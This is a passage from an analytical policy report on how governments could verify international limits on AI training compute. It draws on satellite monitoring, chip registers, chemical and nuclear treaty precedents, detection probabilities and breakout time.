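The other government can also check the entries against one another. Suppose that a company declares 100,000 H100s, a 100-megawatt power supply and a single 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. The power supply is consistent with the number of chips. But as in the earlier example, the chips could have done about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the other government can ask what the company did with the remaining 2.1 × 10^26. The company might answer, perhaps truthfully, that it was serving customers. Cross-checking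 catches careless lies, but a company whose false figures were all consistent would pass.

Public estimates make such lies easier to prepare. Epoch AI's map shows which data centres outsiders already know about, so a cheating government could declare all of those, add a few more for credibility, and leave out a site that nobody had found. The declaration would still be useful, because a large data centre missing from it would, if found, be as incriminating as an unlisted plutonium container. An engineer who knew about such a site would also know that the government had lied.

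### Making private companies report

In 1964 President Johnson could announce cuts in fissile material because the Atomic Energy Commission controlled the plants. Because companies own the chips used for AI, an American president who wanted to declare the country's AI chips would first have to find a law that let the government demand records from companies such as Oracle. Satellite operators, by contrast, can photograph Oracle's data center in Abilene, Texas, without the company's permission.

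President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. For the very largest sites, this was close to the declaration sketched above, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A rival state would want a requirement that is harder to cancel, probably an act of Congress.

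Lee and Hedlin write that China's government has broad authority over technology companies but divides oversight of AI among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and several other bodies. That authority gives Chinese officials an easier start, but the government would have to decide which body collects the figures. Companies also couldn't freely send data abroad themselves, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids them to give data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

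Reports could also expose trade secrets. The dates of a training run may reveal when a company plans to release its next model, and the amount of compute used may reveal how efficient its methods are. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government might owe a company compensation if it disclosed trade secrets the company had submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality. A reporting law would therefore need to say from the start that some of the figures will go to a foreign government.

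Governments could protect companies by exchanging only national totals, but less detailed declarations are harder to check. A total of 10 million H100-equivalents, for example, can't be matched to particular buildings in satellite images. In a country with only two large AI companies, each could also work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. A reasonable compromise would be for states to exchange the location and power of each site, while companies report their chip counts only to their home government. Each company could also publish a hash of its detailed records, so that in a later dispute others could check that the records hadn't been changed.

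Fist and colleagues think these worries are manageable for some kinds of information. They argue that, apart from particular breakthroughs, most leading American and Chinese developers probably already understand the industry's general technical trends, so publishing these trends would change little. Even so, they recommend against forcing companies to publish such information, and would limit legal duties to risk management.

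### How the chemical industry does it

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies have reported to their governments since the late 1990s, and the governments report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty covers many substances that have ordinary civilian uses. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Article VII requires each member to pass laws that bind its companies and to set up a national authority that deals with the OPCW.

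The thresholds are lower for more dangerous chemicals. A plant site has to declare phosgene if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, but for a group of more sensitive chemicals the threshold is between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne. American companies file their declarations with BIS, which also wrote the November rule on AI chips, so the United States already has an office that collects figures from private companies and passes them on under a treaty.

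The treaty also has an annex on confidential information and lets members report some production in broad ranges. For a phosgene plant, these include 200 to 1,000 tonnes and 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Ranges would suit AI companies but would be a poor way to verify a cut, because a plant could reduce its output from 900 tonnes to 250 without changing its declaration.

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997 and gave members 30 days to submit their first declarations. The United States did not submit its industry declaration until 2000, because Congress passed the necessary law only in October 1998 and the government issued the regulations at the end of 1999. With a similar delay, an AI agreement meant to last two or three years could expire before the first report arrived.

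The yearly reports would also be too slow for AI. Companies' figures for past production are due 90 days after the year ends, so other members may not learn about a January event until 15 months later. By then a cluster could have finished several training runs. AI declarations would need prompt notices like those under New START.

American chemical makers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because it restricts trade with countries outside it and they would have lost exports if the United States had not joined. Drug companies, by contrast, fought inspections under the biological weapons treaty. A similar trade rule might lead chip makers to support an AI agreement. The OPCW also helps its members with the peaceful uses of chemistry, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications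 of AI.

The biggest difference between the Chemical Weapons Convention and compute reporting without on-site inspection is that OPCW inspectors visit declared chemical plants. A company that files a false declaration knows that an inspector may come. The convention is therefore good evidence that private companies can tolerate reporting to a treaty body, but weaker evidence that their reports should be trusted without inspections.

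### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China have agreed on very little that would help them exchange reports on compute. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington in September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which nearly match on AI. Both mention a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

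Neither passage on AI mentions chips, compute, limits or verification. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers the whole AI agreement in one three-sentence item. Trump then made clear that he didn't want to go much further, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and saying of sharing with China, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

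Trump sounded different after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". This states an aim but gives the two countries nothing to declare or check.

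VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The incident channel could still matter for compute, because it would give both governments a reason to build the first half of the reporting chain, from companies to their own government. Once companies have a legal duty to report accidents to a particular office, lawmakers can extend that duty to chips and power. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body whose subgroups would include industry representatives, so people who hold the figures would at least take part.

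Experts from the two countries and elsewhere have gone further than either government. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out three approaches to verification that could work together: oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also discuss how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that somebody can check. A declaration needs claims like "this site has 100,000 H100s", because nobody can check a promise to "develop AI responsibly". They say that the methods are at different stages of development, and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and work with officials and companies. They don't speak for either government.

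Others want the US government to pay for that research. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked it to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo develops such tools, so it has an interest in whether the government supports them. Fist and colleagues also recommend speeding up work on verification so that slowing AI down is an option, though they aren't sure it would be worthwhile.

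A chip register would need much less research than the devices. Scher and Thiergart think one could be ready in under a year. The chemical industry's experience suggests that the law behind it could take longer.

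## Could a 30 per cent cut in training compute be verified without inspectors?

A rival government could use satellite images and chip sales to check parts of what a state declares in a register. In a hypothetical case, a state declares 10 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres, about half the capacity on Epoch AI's world map. It says its companies use 40 per cent of this for training and the rest to serve users, and it promises to cut training by 30 per cent without admitting inspectors. If, for simplicity, every site runs at full power and each kilowatt supports one H100-equivalent, the state has 10 million H100-equivalents.

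The cut reduces the power used for training from 4 GW to 2.8 GW. The 1.2 GW difference is 12 per cent of the state's total power (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12), or about as much as Stargate Abilene can draw with all eight buildings running. 1.2 million H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could do about 1.5 × 10^28 operations a year, enough for 150 training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

### Three ways to make the cut

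The state's companies could close data centres, remove chips from data centres that stay open, or switch chips from training to serving users:

| | Closing sites | Retiring chips | Switching chips to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power afterwards | 8.8 GW | 8.8 GW | 10 GW |
| What satellites might show | Cold roofs, missing chillers | Slightly less heat at many sites | Nothing |
| What would rest on trust | Where the chips went; what the other sites are doing | The same, and how many chips have gone | The whole cut |
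| Time needed to reverse it | Months | Weeks, if the chips are in storage | Hours or days |

The times in the bottom row are rough guesses. At Abilene, two buildings started operating about two months after they looked complete in satellite images, and a closed site without chillers would probably take longer.

Closing sites is the easiest method to check. If the state named four sites of 300 megawatts each, all used only for training, and shut them, satellites could show the roofs cooling and crews taking the chillers away. But the companies would still have 6 GW that had been serving users, and they could move their training there. To prove through capacity alone that training used no more than 2.8 GW, the state would have to shrink its whole AI industry to 2.8 GW. No government is likely to accept that cut of 72 per cent in order to prove a cut of 30 per cent.

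If the companies retired chips evenly across all their sites, each site would use 12 per cent less power and look the same. Data centres don't run at full power all the time, so a month of lower use could cause a fall of this size. The state could display the scrapped servers in the open, as New START required for scrapped bombers, but it would have to lay out 150,000 eight-chip servers, and satellite images couldn't show whether the chips were still inside.

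Switching chips from training to serving users would cost the companies least, so the state would probably choose that method. It is also the one that outsiders couldn't check without a meter on the power supply or a device in the building.

### Is 12 per cent enough to notice?

Suppose the other government can estimate the state's total power to within 15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Reeves gave the same margin for a single Soviet site, so this is fairly generous for a whole country. The estimate could be anywhere from 8.5 to 11.5 GW before the cut, and from about 7.5 to 10.1 GW afterwards, even if the state has closed sites exactly as promised.

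If the errors in the two estimates were independent, there would be about a 12 per cent chance that the second estimate showed no fall despite the cut. And if the state had cut nothing, there would be about a 13 per cent chance that the estimates showed a fall of 1.2 GW or more.

Many of the errors would be the same before and after a cut, which makes changes at a known site easier to measure. An analyst who overrates every chiller by 40 per cent would put a 300-megawatt site at 420 megawatts. If the owner removed half the chillers, the estimate would drop to 210. Both figures are too high, but the analyst would correctly conclude that capacity had halved. Changes are also easier to detect at a single site than in the national total, because closing a 300-megawatt site removes all of the site's heat but only 3 per cent of the country's.

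Analysts could therefore confirm the closure of four named sites with little doubt, even though they might miss the same 1.2 GW drop in a national estimate. They would still need the national estimate to find out whether the chips had gone to another site.

### New chips could cancel the cut

A real cut in power might not remain a cut in computing for long. The companies could do as much training with 2.8 GW as they had done with 4 GW if their chips became 43 per cent more efficient on average (1 / 0.7 = 1.43). If the new chips were 2.6 times as efficient as the old ones, as Abilene's are compared with Horinger's, the companies would only have to replace the chips that use 27 per cent of the 2.8 GW. Satellites might show lorries making deliveries while the sites' power use stayed the same.

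The state could avoid this problem by promising a cut in H100-equivalents instead of power, but the other government would then have to rely mostly on sales records and the state's own declaration.

Better algorithms would weaken either promise. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a 30 per cent cut sets the companies back by about four months. Baker and colleagues list increasingly efficient compute among the broader challenges for verification, but think it may be manageable.

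### Sites missing from the list

To secretly offset the whole cut, the state would need 1.2 million H100-equivalents at undeclared sites, such as twelve sites with 100,000 each. Sites that large are difficult to hide, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. If each had a 10 per cent chance of discovery, and these chances were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9^12, or 72 per cent. With a 30 per cent chance for each, it would be about 99 per cent. A state that settled for one hidden site would face only a 10 or 30 per cent chance of discovery.

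Chip counts are currently too incomplete to rule out twelve such sites. Worldwide, 22 per cent of chips are untraced. The same share in the invented state would be 2.2 million chips, nearly twice the cut. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed deal between the United States and China that would make the count much more complete. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the plan, estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In the invented state, the other 1.5 per cent would be 150,000 H100-equivalents, which could do 10^26 operations in 19 days but amount to only an eighth of the cut. However, the plan relies on auditors and inspectors.

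A hidden site might not need the electricity grid either. Scher and Thiergart put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much. The state could also spread its hidden training over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, but one of the methods it counts on is surprise inspections. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI.)

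A state planning to cheat would look for the easiest way to do it, so Baker and colleagues say that a verification system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. Suppose analysts had a 95 per cent chance of noticing that a named site was still running, a 70 per cent chance of finding hidden sites, and a 10 per cent chance of noticing that companies had moved training onto chips meant for serving users. The state would choose the last method, and the overall chance of detection would be about 10 per cent.

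### What would an alarm mean?

Suppose now that the other government has improved its weakest method, perhaps by recruiting a source inside one of the companies. The whole system has a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating and a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. Before looking at the evidence, the government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the state is cheating. Out of 1,000 states like this one, the results would be:

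| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Complying | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

After an alarm, the chance that the state is cheating is 60 / 105, or about 57 per cent. If there is no alarm, it is 40 / 895, or about 4.5 per cent.

An alarm would justify a much closer look but hardly a public accusation, since more than four in ten alarms would be false. A second alarm from an independent method with the same error rates would raise the chance of cheating to 94 per cent. The method needs to be independent because two analysts looking at the same chillers could easily make the same mistake.

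The absence of an alarm would be moderately reassuring, as it would cut the government's suspicion by more than half. A higher detection rate would make it more reassuring. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), IAEA modelling aims at about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. At that rate, the chance of cheating would be 1.2 per cent without an alarm and 67 per cent after one. Reducing false alarms from 5 to 1 per cent instead would raise the chance of cheating after an alarm to 87 per cent, but the chance without an alarm would still be 4.3 per cent.

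The government's initial suspicion matters just as much. An alarm would raise a 1 per cent suspicion to only 11 per cent, but it would raise a 50 per cent suspicion to 92 per cent. If there were no alarm, the 50 per cent suspicion would fall only to 30 per cent. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* discusses a similar problem with mobile missiles hidden among many shelters. Even when the watching side can look inside shelters chosen at random, the same results can seem to confirm either compliance or cheating, depending on which it expected.

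### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

Whether a 4.5 per cent chance of undetected cheating is acceptable depends on how much harm the cheating could do. Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, American officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if they would detect any militarily significant Soviet cheating in time to respond. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, argued that this put the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to escape notice wouldn't be worth the political risk and cheating large enough to matter would be visible.

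Some senators disliked the word "adequate". One suggested that Brown's wife would be suspicious if he told her he had been "adequately faithful", and Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. SIPRI takes his answer seriously, because governments that can't agree on an adequate standard will end up with no arms control.

The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification but defined it in much the same way, although the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes the new standard as stricter, with an emphasis on on-site inspection. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, telling senators that effective verification meant detecting militarily significant violations in time to deny the other side any benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that it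 should also reveal patterns of marginal violations. In the invented case, verification might meet Nitze's test even if it missed a state using 2.9 GW for training instead of 2.8, but Baker's test would require detecting the excess, which no satellite could do.

Even with inspectors, the United States missed violations that were more than marginal. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty, but it had supplied 72 SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. The United States learned of them in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its SS-23s. Hafemeister doesn't think the treaty's other violations were militarily significant, and he finds the SS-23 case confusing because the United States had a similar arrangement with West Germany.

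A violation can also be politically significant without mattering much militarily. Under one proposal, verification of a ban on producing fissile material would have counted as adequate if it could detect secret production equal to 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. That would have allowed the Soviet Union about 1 per cent a year, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown expected a president who defended such a standard to end up on the front page of *The New York Times*. For the invented state, 1 per cent would be 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a government that tolerated a hidden cluster of that size would find that just as hard to defend.

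The tolerable amount also depends on how deep the cut is, as the JASON scientists noted for warheads. A hidden 100-megawatt cluster would add less than 4 per cent to the invented state's 2.8 GW of training, but it would double the total if the state had promised to keep only 100 megawatts. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that inspection should therefore increase as arsenals shrink. SIPRI objects that he assumed distrust would stay constant, whereas countries that had disarmed that far would probably trust each other more. After 1961, demands for verification increased while arsenals were growing.

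### Three inspections or seven?

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how much doubt about compliance to accept under a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Khrushchev had offered, after the Cuban missile crisis, to allow two or three inspections a year. On 1 April the United States and Britain asked for seven. The three countries made no further progress on inspections before signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty that August.

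Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks anyone designing limits on AI should study this dispute. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

The difference between three and seven inspections mattered, though. By 1965 the agency estimated that a seismic network would fail to identify about nine tremors a year above magnitude 4.5. If one of the nine was a secret test and inspectors picked sites at random, three inspections would have a 33 per cent chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 78 per cent chance. SIPRI describes a similar disagreement between people who want a 90 per cent chance of detection, so that they can feel sure, and people who think 30 per cent is enough to deter cheating.

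The argument continued even as seismographs improved. In 1965 the agency noted that three inspections would detect as much as seven would have in 1963, but the Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer to allow inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a few inspections would make little difference, because nobody would ask to inspect the site of a test that had gone undetected. They also believed that secret tests could change the military balance, while the agency thought any test small enough to escape detection was unlikely to do so.

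### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to turn a violation into an advantage. It matters because even perfect detection is useless if it comes too late for others to respond.

If the hypothetical state had switched 1.2 million H100-equivalents to serving users, it could switch them back to training almost at once. If the companies could link them efficiently, these chips could do as much computing in seven and a half days as the 100,000 chips in the earlier example did in 90. A government that received monthly electricity figures might learn about the run only after it had ended. By then, as Daley says, the developer could have copied the model, so the figures would arrive too late to serve as a warning. He wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and agreed penalties such as extra inspections or loss of market access.

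Tom Davidson made a related criticism of the AI Futures Project's plan, which would let computing capacity grow while keeping much of it out of AI research. *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work on the plan, summarises his worry that this spare compute would be "dry tinder", which companies could quickly redirect to research if the deal collapsed. The list suggests a version that limits compute itself, which would also be easier to enforce. In the invented case, closing sites and destroying the chips would give other governments months to react.

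### Does better monitoring expose more secrets?

Daley argues that collecting more data to resolve these doubts could make an agreement harder to reach. The records that show whether a company is complying can also show how often it runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how fast the country could mobilise its computing power. Better AI tools would extract more from the same records, including old ones that a rival had stored. A state that fears this will share less, so its rival will have more doubts and ask for more access, which will make the state more fearful.

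His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is that the monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and the monitored state should be able to check what information left the building. He accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and that nobody has yet shown such a system working against a hostile state. He also wants both sides to test monitoring methods together before they settle their negotiating positions, as scientists did for the test ban, though that took two decades.

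AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes nearly the opposite view and proposes that inspectors work alongside staff at AI companies and data centres, question them and examine the equipment, much as inspectors do at banks and nuclear power plants. This would probably catch most large violations at known sites. But it doesn't answer Daley, because a government that fears exposing its secrets is unlikely to let the inspectors in.

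A state that wanted to protect its secrets could close a named data centre instead of switching it from training to serving users. Closing it would be more expensive, but a rival watching the closure would learn little else. To verify the switch, the rival would need much more revealing information. After a closure, the state would still have to show that training had not moved to other sites.

### A decisive lead or an early warning?

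Daley proposes a more modest measure than a cut. States would declare large training runs in advance and let others monitor them, but could keep developing AI. He thinks this could appeal to both the United States and China if neither expects a small lead to last. Each would lose some secrecy but would have less reason to fear a surprise. But if a large lead would be permanent and decisive, the leading country would have little reason to give warning.

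The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison with weapons altogether. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability that countries compete for through chips, factories, talent and energy, and argues that arms control was never designed to count and cap such things. The invented case partly supports this argument, since outsiders could count much of the state's capacity but not the part used for training.

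People who want limits on AI also disagree about how much hidden computing would be dangerous. Four of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares set a maximum size for a training run, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach the lowest limit in about three days but would need nearly eight years to reach the highest. Governments would therefore have to find such a site almost immediately if they chose the lowest limit, but could probably ignore it for a while if they chose the highest.

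Under the JASON scientists' formula for deterrence, this disagreement greatly affects how likely detection must be to deter cheating. With a 60 per cent chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile only if a state values success at more than 1.5 times what it would lose by being caught. If a hidden run would bring only a few months' advantage, the losses from trade sanctions might outweigh it. But if a state valued success at a hundred times the penalty, the chance of detection would have to exceed 99 per cent to deter it.
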